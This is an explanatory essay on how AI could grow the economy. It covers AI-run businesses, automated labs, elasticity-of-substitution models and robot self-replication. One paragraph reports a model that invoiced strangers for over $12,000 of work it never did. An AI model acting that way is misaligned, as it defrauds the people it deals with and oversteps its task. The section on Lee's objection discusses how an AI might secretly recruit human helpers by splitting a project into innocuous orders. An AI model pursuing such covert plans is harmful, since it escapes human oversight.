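Better record-keeping would fix those mistakes without giving either AI a body. Other mistakes happened because the AI wasn't in the room. According to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. But a remote human manager would have asked what equipment the kitchen had, so a question or a photograph would have been enough to prevent even this mistake.

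The café's early losses overstate how badly it was doing, because much of the money went on setting it up. It had made more than $5,700 in sales by May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. The later results are harder to excuse. In November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Mona's cost would matter much less in a café with 300 customers a day, if managing them took about the same amount of computing. Many small shops run by people also fail, and nobody ran a comparison shop with the same budget and a human manager.

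The online businesses had no premises to run and still lost money, which suggests that the lack of a body is not the main reason for the losses. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales in Andon Labs' test, mostly of funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. By Faisal's account, it turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, because it spent so little. The models had only three days to build a business, so these results are weak evidence of how they would do over a year.

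Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a less restrained test. The company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and no model earned anything. An AI that behaves like this will soon lose its payment account, even if it is good at writing websites.

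Results in simulations look much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500. The simulation tests whether a model can keep track of stock and prices for a long time, which is the skill Mona lacked. It is probably a poor test of whether a model can find real customers.

### Experiments in automated laboratories

A robotic laboratory accepts experiments as files, much as an online workshop accepts designs. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory to look for cheaper ways of doing cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells.

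GPT-5 specified the ingredients and amounts for each small well of a plastic plate. Software rejected any design that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots mixed the liquids and measured how much protein each mixture produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. People still handled the ingredients and helped improve the procedure.

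This is a stronger result than any of the shops' profits, but the task suited automation unusually well. Every experiment used the same few movements with different amounts of liquid, and an instrument could measure success as a single number. The work covered only one protein, and it doesn't show how much of the result came from GPT-5's ideas and how much from being able to test thousands of mixtures at a time. Developing a new battery or running a drug trial would need different equipment and a lot more human work.

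Faster thinking saves little time when experiments take much longer to run than to plan. Suppose the AI takes an hour to plan a round of experiments and the laboratory takes five days to run it. An AI ten times as fast would shorten the 121-hour cycle by 54 minutes, or less than 1%. The time needed for laboratory work is the limit on speed that Amodei had in mind. Running more experiments at once or choosing better ones would help more than faster thinking.

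### AI-directed human labour

An AI could also direct people who already have manual jobs. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this as the first stage of a rapid expansion of industry. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, perhaps just their phones, and an AI would advise each of them as they worked. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage needs better AI but no better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories.

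Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three numbers. Workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times as productive through better organization, and about twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The factor of two for better workers rests partly on studies in which a firm's best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. Forethought also cites American labourers' wages of $13 to $26 an hour, but that compares the top of a range with the bottom, and wages depend on where people live as well as how much they produce. A larger problem is that advice can pass on the best workers' knowledge but not their strength or quick hands. Suppose a fitter spends five hours of an eight-hour day working with tools and three hours looking for parts, waiting and redoing mistakes.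 Perfect advice that eliminated those three hours would raise output by a factor of 8/5, or 1.6. On an assembly line the immediate gain may be zero, since a worker who finishes early has to wait for the next product.

The factor of three for organization comes from comparing top firms with the average. Top firms may have better management, but they also tend to have newer machines and better workers. If their workers are 1.5 times as productive as average, only a factor of two remains for everything else, and multiplying by the full three counts the workers' higher productivity twice. Experiments on management alone have found much smaller effects. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free consulting for Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. An AI that advised every plant continuously might do far better than a few months of consulting, but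 it would have to manage much better than Luna does.

Rich countries have many office workers they could draw on to double the number of manual workers, but these people would need training, and some would be unable or unwilling to lay pipes. They would also need equipment. A workshop with ten mills and ten machinists can roughly double its output by hiring ten more machinists for a night shift, but a chip plant that already runs day and night gains little from extra people.

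Economists often represent this with a formula in which, if the amount of equipment stays the same, output is proportional to labour raised to a power below one. That power is usually labour's share of income, which is about 0.6.

 

```
Forethought's calculation:           2 × 3 × 2          = 12
With the same equipment:             (2 × 2)^0.6 × 3    = 6.9
And with the smaller factors above:  (1.6 × 2)^0.6 × 2  = 4.0
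```

The second line keeps Forethought's factors but holds the equipment fixed. The third also uses 1.6 for better workers and 2 for organization. Holding the equipment fixed becomes too pessimistic after a few years, because the workers would be building more of it. Even the third line leaves out materials, though. A factory that makes four times as many brackets needs nearly four times as much aluminium, so mines, smelters and power stations would have to expand too.

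A fourfold increase would still be enormous, equal to 47 years of growth at 3% a year. Forethought's basic idea therefore holds even with a much lower estimate, but its tenfold figure depends on three generous, overlapping factors. Forethought warns that human adaptability and regulation could slow the change. Workers might also object to an AI watching them all day, or treat its advice the way Carson treats some of Luna's requests.

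### Lee's objection

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could get enough people to help it. His 2023 Understanding AI article *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* uses the atomic bomb as its main example. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that such a bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The resulting Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs.

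Lee argues that an AI with a brilliant invention would be in Szilard's position or a worse one. It would need skilled workers, laboratories and factories, each of which depends on further layers of tools and people. Lee accepts that an AI might trick some people into sending it money. But a secret project needs people who will help for months or years without telling their friends and families, and Lee finds it hard to see how an AI could inspire such loyalty when it has no friends and can't meet anyone in person. (Lee adds that the AI would also need people to keep its data centres running.)

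Yudkowsky and Soares's examples answer only part of this. Crime bosses in prison usually built their organizations in person before they were arrested. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, which shows that people can become attached to an AI. But complaining to a company is much easier than spending two years on a secret project. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If they are right, Lee's point about numbers is much weaker, but nobody can test their claim with today's systems.

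Most workers don't need to be loyal to a project or even know its purpose. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers had a wage and instructions for their part of the work, but did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Mona's baristas make coffee on similar terms, and machinists who make a bracket rarely ask what it is for. An AI with enough money could divide a large project into ordinary-looking orders, although somebody would eventually have to put the pieces together.

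Lee's objection is therefore much stronger against an AI acting secretly than against one working openly for a company. A company can provide money, contracts and staff, and its employees have no reason to hide what they do. But the company also keeps the final say, as Truman did. When Luna recommended dismissing the worker who kept arriving late, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out, and could have refused.

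## How much the economy could grow if AI did only computer work

Suppose AI could do everything people now do from a computer, cheaply and in any quantity, while people still did all the physical work. Matthew Barnett analyzed this case in 2025 for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and concluded that the American economy would very likely more than double and probably grow tenfold. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a very similar calculation and get an increase of less than a fifth. Both start with remote work at about a third of the total, but they disagree about how far extra remote work can make up for a shortage of physical work.

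### The remote third

Barnett had the AI model GPT-4o label every job task in the O*NET database as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% were remote. (Binder's higher figure of 53% was for a hypothetical economy, and it included unnecessary activities.)

An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. The two figures are similar but measure different things. Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs, using survey answers such as whether people work outdoors every day. By Barnett's labels, the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations. Barnett suggests that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what they could do adequately from home.

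Many remote tasks therefore belong to jobs that also need somebody on site. An electrician might write quotes and order parts on a laptop in the morning and wire a kitchen in the afternoon. If AI took over the paperwork, the electrician would have more time for wiring.

Remote jobs also pay better than average. The 37% of American jobs that Dingel and Neiman say can be done from home account for about 46% of wages. That is slightly below the 50% threshold in Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI, although his threshold applies to wages worldwide.

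### Working through the formula

Barnett uses a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution production function:

```
Y = A [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)        where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)
```

Y is the economy's output, R is the amount of remote work, and N is the amount of non-remote work. The weight α is the initial importance of remote work, which Barnett sets at 0.34. A is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and ρ is σ rewritten in a form that suits the algebra. The equation doesn't include machines, land or materials.

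If A, R and N all start at 1, so does Y. Now take σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The formula becomes

```
Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)
```

As AI increases R, the first term shrinks towards zero, and output rises towards a limit of 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The limit exists because, even when office work is free and unlimited, the economy has the same number of cooks and electricians as before.

Barnett assumes that half of the people who lost remote work would take physical jobs. Out of every 100 workers, 17 would join the 66 already doing physical work. N would then rise to 83/66, or 1.26, and output to 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9. This is roughly the doubling in Barnett's pessimistic scenario.

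The same calculation gives very different answers for other values of σ. Here remote work increases a hundredfold:

| σ | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if half the displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 31 |

Output has a ceiling, however much remote work AI supplies, only if σ is below 1. In Barnett's optimistic scenario, where σ = 10, a thousandfold increase in remote work would multiply output by about 300. Raising σ from 4 to 10 hardly changes the result, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 triples it. So it is important to find out whether σ is well below 1.

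Doubling the economy in ten years would take growth of about 7% a year, and increasing it tenfold would take about 26%. American income per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Even the pessimistic scenario would therefore mean much faster growth than in the past, if it happened that quickly.

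The ceiling also depends on α, which should reflect the value of the work. A simple count of tasks weights them all equally. If α were 0.46, in line with Dingel and Neiman's share of wages, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.5 to about 1.85, before anybody changed jobs.

A hundredfold increase would also require a lot of chips. A third of the American workforce is more than 50 million people, so Barnett's scenarios require billions of digital workers. Epoch AI's more recent *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. This limit matters less if σ is low. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in remote work already raises output to 1.44, close to the ceiling of 1.5. If σ is high, adding billions more digital workers would raise output much further.

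### Was the pandemic a test?

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ is the shift to remote work in 2020, when roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home. GDP fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, which was less than many economists had expected. Barnett thinks the fall may have been largely due to the millions who stopped working altogether.

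To see why this might point to a high σ, suppose 34 of every 100 workers were remote and 33 of the other 66 joined them. N would halve and R would nearly double. Output would fall by a third if σ were 0.5, but by only 2% if σ were 10. Barnett fitted the formula to American data since 2008 and got σ = 12.9, but advised taking the exact value with "a huge grain of salt".

But N probably didn't halve in the sense that matters here. Accountants working from home still did accounts, and companies didn't use them to replace physical workers such as plumbers. The tasks that moved home were the ones people could most easily do through a computer, so their success there is poor evidence about the tasks that didn't move. Government spending also held up output in 2020, and the formula doesn't allow for that.

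People working from home during the pandemic could not have carried on for long without the people who still had to go in to run power stations and pack and deliver groceries. The pandemic showed that a large part of the economy can work remotely while the rest keeps going in person, but not whether more remote work can make up for less in-person work.

Barnett partly anticipates this, noting that σ may be ordinary and the share of work that people can do remotely may be larger than it looked. He argues that the conclusion would be the same, because AI would then have more work to take over. He is right about the doubling but not about the tenfold increase. With σ = 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, output could rise tenfold only if remote work were nine-tenths of all work.

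### Skilled workers and food

The other evidence comes from studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. A review that Barnett cites collected 682 estimates from 72 studies, and most of the estimates were between 1 and 3. It found signs that researchers tended to publish the lower estimates, which suggests the true value is nearer 4.

This is better evidence than the pandemic because it comes from many countries and periods. But skilled work isn't the same as remote work. Surgeons are highly skilled and have to be in the room, while someone who answers customers' emails may have had a week's training. The studies also cover fairly ordinary changes, such as a rise in the number of graduates, and nobody has observed a hundredfold increase. A country that doubles its graduates over a generation can adjust by putting them in charge of smaller teams or moving into industries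 that need them.

For a lower limit, Barnett uses the elasticity of substitution between food and everything else, which economists often set at about 0.5. Food ought to be an extreme case, because other goods can't replace it. But demand for food is an odd guide to production. A car factory that runs out of brake pads can't use extra windscreens instead. Estimates of how easily industries can swap one bought-in material for another are often close to zero, so a σ below 0.5 is quite possible.

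### How a high elasticity can hide a limit

Even if σ is high today, it may not stay high. The formula treats σ as a constant, but σ measures how the economy responds to a small change from its current state.

Imagine an economy of 100 workers, 35 remote and 65 in-person, who work in teams of four. A team in a design firm has three remote workers and one in-person worker. A team in a building firm has one remote worker and three in-person workers. Every team's output is worth the same, and customers don't mind which kind they buy. The economy has 5 design teams and 20 building teams, which together employ all 100 workers.

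If four AI remote workers then join this economy, the building firms shrink slightly, the design firms hire the people who leave, and the economy ends up with 26 teams instead of 25. Adding four in-person workers instead would have had the same effect. An economist measuring σ at this point would conclude that it is infinite, meaning the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes.

This continues until every in-person worker is in a design team. There are then 65 teams, with 195 remote workers, and output is 2.6 times what it was. Further AI workers add nothing, because each new team needs someone on site and nobody is left. The economy's σ has fallen from infinity to zero without any change in technology or tastes.

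Real firms would find ways to manage with fewer people on site. But the example shows why a σ of 4 or even 12.9, measured from modest changes, can't justify the 31 in the table.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti think σ is well below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so output depends mostly on the tasks the economy does worst, which they call "weak links". Machines and people can replace each other within a task, but a huge amount of one task can't make up for the lack of another.

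They start with a case like Barnett's. If AI does some tasks without limit and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

```
(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))
```

where s is the share of national income that those tasks earned beforehand. This is Barnett's formula with R unlimited and s in place of α. Jones and Tonetti note that about two-thirds of GDP goes to labour and suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is a third. With σ = 0.5, output rises by 50%, nearly the same as in the first example above. Their January 2026 version used that value. The March version of Jones and Tonetti lowers σ to 0.3, and the gain drops to 18%.

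Jones has since published a journal article in which replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist. Cognitive labour is half of all inputs in that article, so the formula gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2. The effects of the larger share and the lower σ nearly cancel out.

Their case for a low σ rests partly on studies of labour and machinery, which typically find values around 0.5. Computers provide more interesting evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent an ever larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper. Instead, computers' share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Barnett himself mentions that farming shrank in the same way. It once made up most of the economy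 in many countries and is now 1–2% of American GDP, because people didn't want unlimited food.

Computers are an imperfect comparison because for most of that period they could do only a narrow range of tasks. An AI that can do any remote job might spread into many more uses. Still, this is direct evidence of what happened when one input became almost free, and it suggests that σ is below 1.

### The 4% and 19% forecasts

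Jones and Tonetti's best-known result, from the January version of their paper, is that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than if the economy kept growing at its usual rate. These figures come from a second model, in which automation continues roughly as it has since 1950 and gradually speeds up, because machines also help to produce new ideas. They are not estimates for a world in which AI has taken over all remote work.

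The March version replaces these figures with two scenarios. If automation follows the pattern of American business as a whole, incomes are 13% higher by 2060 than they would otherwise have been. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy could do that, but it shows how strongly the model's growth feeds on itself once the last weak links are gone.)

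The projections have continued to change. In slides from May for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth reaches 13% in the fast scenario. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives the date as 2040 and the new value of σ as 0.2. The same research now supports both a barely noticeable change and the fastest growth in American history. However, the fast scenario requires all kinds of machines to improve like computers, including those that do physical work.

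The model also depends on ChatGPT's estimates of what fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each period. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list about a hundred or more tasks for each industry and estimate how far each was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". Based on these estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

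Their basic point holds despite such doubts. Even if machines did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity, the model's output would be only 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3, because the 5% of tasks still done by people would limit it. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as one example of work that people may still be doing for decades, and it is also among the hardest jobs for robots.

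Bayesian Investor replies that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects robots to match a typical person at general-purpose work around the end of this decade. On that view, growth could exceed 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is mostly about robots. If Bayesian Investor is right, AI will soon move beyond computer work, and the growth will come from machines that can do physical work and build more machines. Bayesian Investor gives no reason to expect a higher σ while AI still does only computer work.

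In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the divide between the two camps largely to weak links. If AI does only computer work, the economists seem to have the better argument. An increase in economic output of 20% to 100% fits most of the evidence, while a tenfold increase requires σ to stay high far outside the range in which anyone has measured it.

All these calculations hold the technology of physical work fixed, so their growth estimates may be too low. When remote work is unlimited and σ is below 1, output is proportional to N, so doubling physical workers' productivity doubles output. AI would raise their productivity if it directed them well or designed better tools for them, though somebody would first have to make the tools.

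### Epoch's model of partial automation

Epoch AI has also built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), of the period in which AI can do some tasks and not others. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, the resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output from automation pays for more investment. Partial automation can therefore speed up growth before AI can do everything. Several things slow this down, including the tasks that still need people, limits on energy and the cost of building up machinery quickly.

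In GATE's two extreme cases, workers whose tasks AI takes over either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. Applying these cases to Barnett's formula, with σ = 0.5 and unlimited remote work, gives an output of 2.3 times the starting level if everyone moves and 1.5 times if everyone leaves. Retraining office workers could therefore add more to output than the 50% gain from the AI itself.

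GATE doesn't separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which is a serious limitation here. A simulation in which AI has automated a third of all tasks is therefore not a forecast of what would happen if AI automated only the third that can be done remotely. In GATE, more computing power is enough to automate the next task, but automating a factory task may also require a robot that can thread a cable.

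### What AI has done to output so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, mostly in June 2026. They find that AI's effects on overall productivity growth appear small so far, and that the recent pickup in that growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Effects on employment are also small and somewhat mixed, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

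Building the infrastructure for AI has had a bigger effect. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. This spending counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later uses the data centres productively. Much of it pays for physical work, such as pouring concrete and making chips.

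Official statistics may miss part of the gain. Epoch AI calculates that they have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Correcting it would make the AI industry look larger, but wouldn't show that the industry's customers had become more productive.

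Forecasts for the next decade vary widely even when economists use the same method. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024 as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, but with different assumptions about the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.7. Over ten years, AI would add at most 1% to productivity under Acemoglu's forecast and about 7% under Aghion and Bunel's.

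The small effects so far don't settle the dispute about σ. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and current models can't do every remote job, so both sides would expect small effects. The share of income that businesses spend on AI should be more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If σ is below 1, AI's share of spending should eventually shrink as the price falls, as happened with computers and food. The share has been rising instead, but AI has also become able to do many more tasks, which would raise the share for a while whatever the value of σ.

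## How fast automated industry could copy itself

When AI does only computer work, the number of people available for physical work limits the economy. Robots that could do the physical work would remove this limit, because factories can make more robots. Growth would then depend on how long a set of machines takes to produce another set, along with the buildings, mines and power stations they need. Forethought and Binder both estimate that this would take roughly a year with present-day production methods.

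### Two quick estimates

Forethought compares what American factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought mistakenly writes "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that added value went into new buildings and equipment, duplicating the existing stock would take 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years.

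It would take less time, since the new factories would start producing before the set was complete. With continuous reinvestment, the stock would double in 1.4 years, or 1.7 if 8% of it wore out each year.

Forethought also lengthens its estimate of the doubling time because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would cost something even if they were cheaper than workers. It shortens the estimate because automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is a year or less. The management factor seems high compared with the gains from the consulting experiment in Indian textile plants. The estimate also leaves out the power stations and mines that supply the factories, which would have to double too.

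The other estimate starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot works three times as many hours because it doesn't need time off, and Forethought assumes that AI direction makes it twice as productive per hour. It therefore does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

But today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the robot factory. If a factory lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots has to cover about a tenth of its cost. If the number of robots doubles every year, the price has to cover the cost of a new factory within one year, so this part of it could rise tenfold. With a doubling time of two years it would rise fivefold, but a robot does nearly five times as much work in two years as in five months, which would roughly offset the increase. Forethought therefore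 lengthens its estimate to one or two years. It then supposes that half of a robot's cost is human desk work, which AI would do almost for free, and this brings the estimate back to about a year. Forethought puts less weight on this method, and elsewhere in the same note gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

Binder calculates a much shorter payback time for the robot alone. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock does about $263,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Today's best humanoids fall far short of this. The Robot Report cites a leading developer whose robots cost several hundred thousand dollars each. A $300,000 robot working at 40% of a person's speed, roughly the speed UBTECH reported for its Walker S2, would need nearly three years of nonstop work to pay for itself, not counting repairs. A company with that much work to do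 could usually buy specialized machinery that pays for itself sooner.

### How fast robots could get cheaper

Manufacturing costs usually fall as companies make more of a product, a pattern known as an experience curve. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts with about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each and assumes that costs fall by 20% whenever production doubles, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the cost would fall to $100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $10,700. Estimates of the fall per doubling in other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000, and at 40% it would cost about $600, which is hard to believe.

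Cheaper robots would also multiply faster. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings, a robot population that at first doubled every year would double every six months after three doublings, and every three months after six.

These curves become unreliable when extended very far. If Forethought continues them until there are as many robots as 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power, the final doubling time is anything from a few days to less than a second. Animals may be a better guide to the limit on doubling speed. In good conditions, rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

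### Input-output tables

Both of Forethought's estimates treat all machinery as the same, but a robot factory can't expand without more steel, and a steelworks can't expand without more electricity. Input-output tables treat these industries separately. Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast industry could prepare for another war.

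The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates this rate, now known as the von Neumann growth rate, for American industry with robots and AI in place of workers.

A two-industry economy is enough to show the method. One industry makes machines, including buildings, and the other makes materials and energy. Each column below lists what an industry needs to produce $1 of output a year:

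```
                          Machine makers   Materials makers
A (used up each year)
   machines and parts          0.2               0.3
   materials and energy        0.1               0.2
K (equipment in place)
   machines                    1.0               1.4
   materials and energy        0                 0
```

The goods in A go into the product or wear out almost at once. K is the equipment that stays in the factory, of which 8% wears out each year. Suppose the economy makes $8 billion of machines and $1 billion of materials a year:

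```
Materials used up     = 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0
Machines used up      = 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.9
Machines left over    = 8 - 1.9           = 6.1
Machines in place     = 1.0 × 8 + 1.4 × 1 = 9.4
Growth before wear    = 6.1 / 9.4         = 0.65
Growth after wear     = 0.65 - 0.08       = 0.57 a year
```

This 8-to-1 mix gives the fastest steady growth because the two industries use exactly as much material as the economy makes. A larger share of machines would leave the economy short of materials, and a smaller share would leave materials unused and produce fewer new machines. The economy grows continuously at 0.57 a year, so it doubles in ln 2/0.57 years, or about 15 months.

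Finding the right mix for hundreds of industries takes some matrix algebra. Let x be the list of outputs, g the growth rate and δ the share of equipment that wears out each year. Output has to cover the inputs, the replacements and the new equipment:

```
x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx

which gives   g = 1/λ - δ
```

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A)⁻¹K, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. If a matrix scales a list of numbers without changing their proportions, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. In the example those proportions are 8 to 1, and λ is 9.4/6.1, or 1.54. So λ is the number of years the economy would need to make as much equipment as it already has, at a constant rate of production.

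If these factories ran two shifts instead of one and the machines wore out no faster, each dollar of output would need half as much equipment, and g would rise from 0.57 to 1.22.

### The result for American industry

Binder uses American tables for 398 industries, adds one industry that makes robots and one that runs data centres, and lets different kinds of equipment wear out at different rates. In the central case, factories run around the clock except for maintenance, a robot body costs $30,000, and a server with eight AI chips does the thinking for about 130 workers. The economy grows at a rate of 0.788 a year, doubling every ten or eleven months. Construction and machinery make up more than a third of its output, while robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

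This is growth in physical output, so it can't be compared directly with economists' GDP forecasts. Binder doesn't convert it into GDP because goods that machines make without workers would become very cheap.

| Change to the central case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Factories keep their present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
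| Buildings come into use a year late, equipment three months late | 0.57 | 15 months |
| Mines and oil and gas fields need five times the equipment | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All electricity is nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All electricity is solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment, with delays of six months for buildings and one for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
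| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

None of these changes brings growth down anywhere near today's few percent a year. In the table, a tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing cuts the growth rate by more than 40%, although Binder writes in a later article that it would not significantly affect the rate. Several bad cases together would slow growth more than any one of them.

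Delays matter because the rest of the economy keeps growing while a building is unfinished. If a building takes L years to come into use and the economy grows at rate g, the economy expands by a factor of e^(gL) during the delay, which in effect multiplies the building's cost by the same factor. In the two-industry example, a six-month delay for all equipment would lower the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.44. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders add the materials gradually. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could cut the typical time to between three and six months.

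The last row of the table depends on how much people choose to save. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If two countries of equal size could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, but one consumed half of its output instead, the other would be more than twice its size after two years.

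The result doesn't seem to be specific to the United States. With coarser tables, free labour and present working hours, Binder gets 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. Most of the other countries fall between Germany and France. Binder sets aside the higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems with the data. China, the largest manufacturer, is not among the 18 countries.

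The agreement between Binder and Forethought adds little confidence, because Forethought says Binder helped suggest its factory method. But both estimates leave out most of the ways AI could improve production. When the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes the offices and other capital that exist only for human workers, the growth rate rises to 1.15 a year, or a doubling every seven months.

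### Energy and minerals

With current technology, energy limits growth more tightly than any other industry. Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. Machine tools take about a month, oil and gas extraction about 40 days, and electricity from present-day solar farms nearly 19 months. An economy that ran entirely on such farms could not grow faster than 0.64 a year, even if making everything else required no inputs. Including the rest of industry lowers the limit to 0.48. Storage would lower it further, and running a factory overnight would take more than the four hours of batteries in the table above.

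Better solar equipment could greatly raise the limit. Today's panels are heavy because they have to last for decades outdoors, which makes little sense in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder designs a system of thin panels, power lines and batteries that lasts only one year, and estimates that it could double in about 16 days, including the factories that make it. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The estimate also covers only the energy system, and the rest of the economy might grow more slowly.

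Metals are a smaller problem, at least at first. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take about another 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to mine poorer ore. The average grade has already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. In an economy five times as large, the poorest ore in use would be about 0.25% copper, and mines would have to process twice as much rock per tonne of metal.

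In an economy ten times as large, the grade of copper ore would approach 0.1%. Below that grade, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and in most motors if they can be about 30% larger. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Dysprosium, which is needed for the strongest heat-resistant magnets, may be a tighter limit for compact robot motors.

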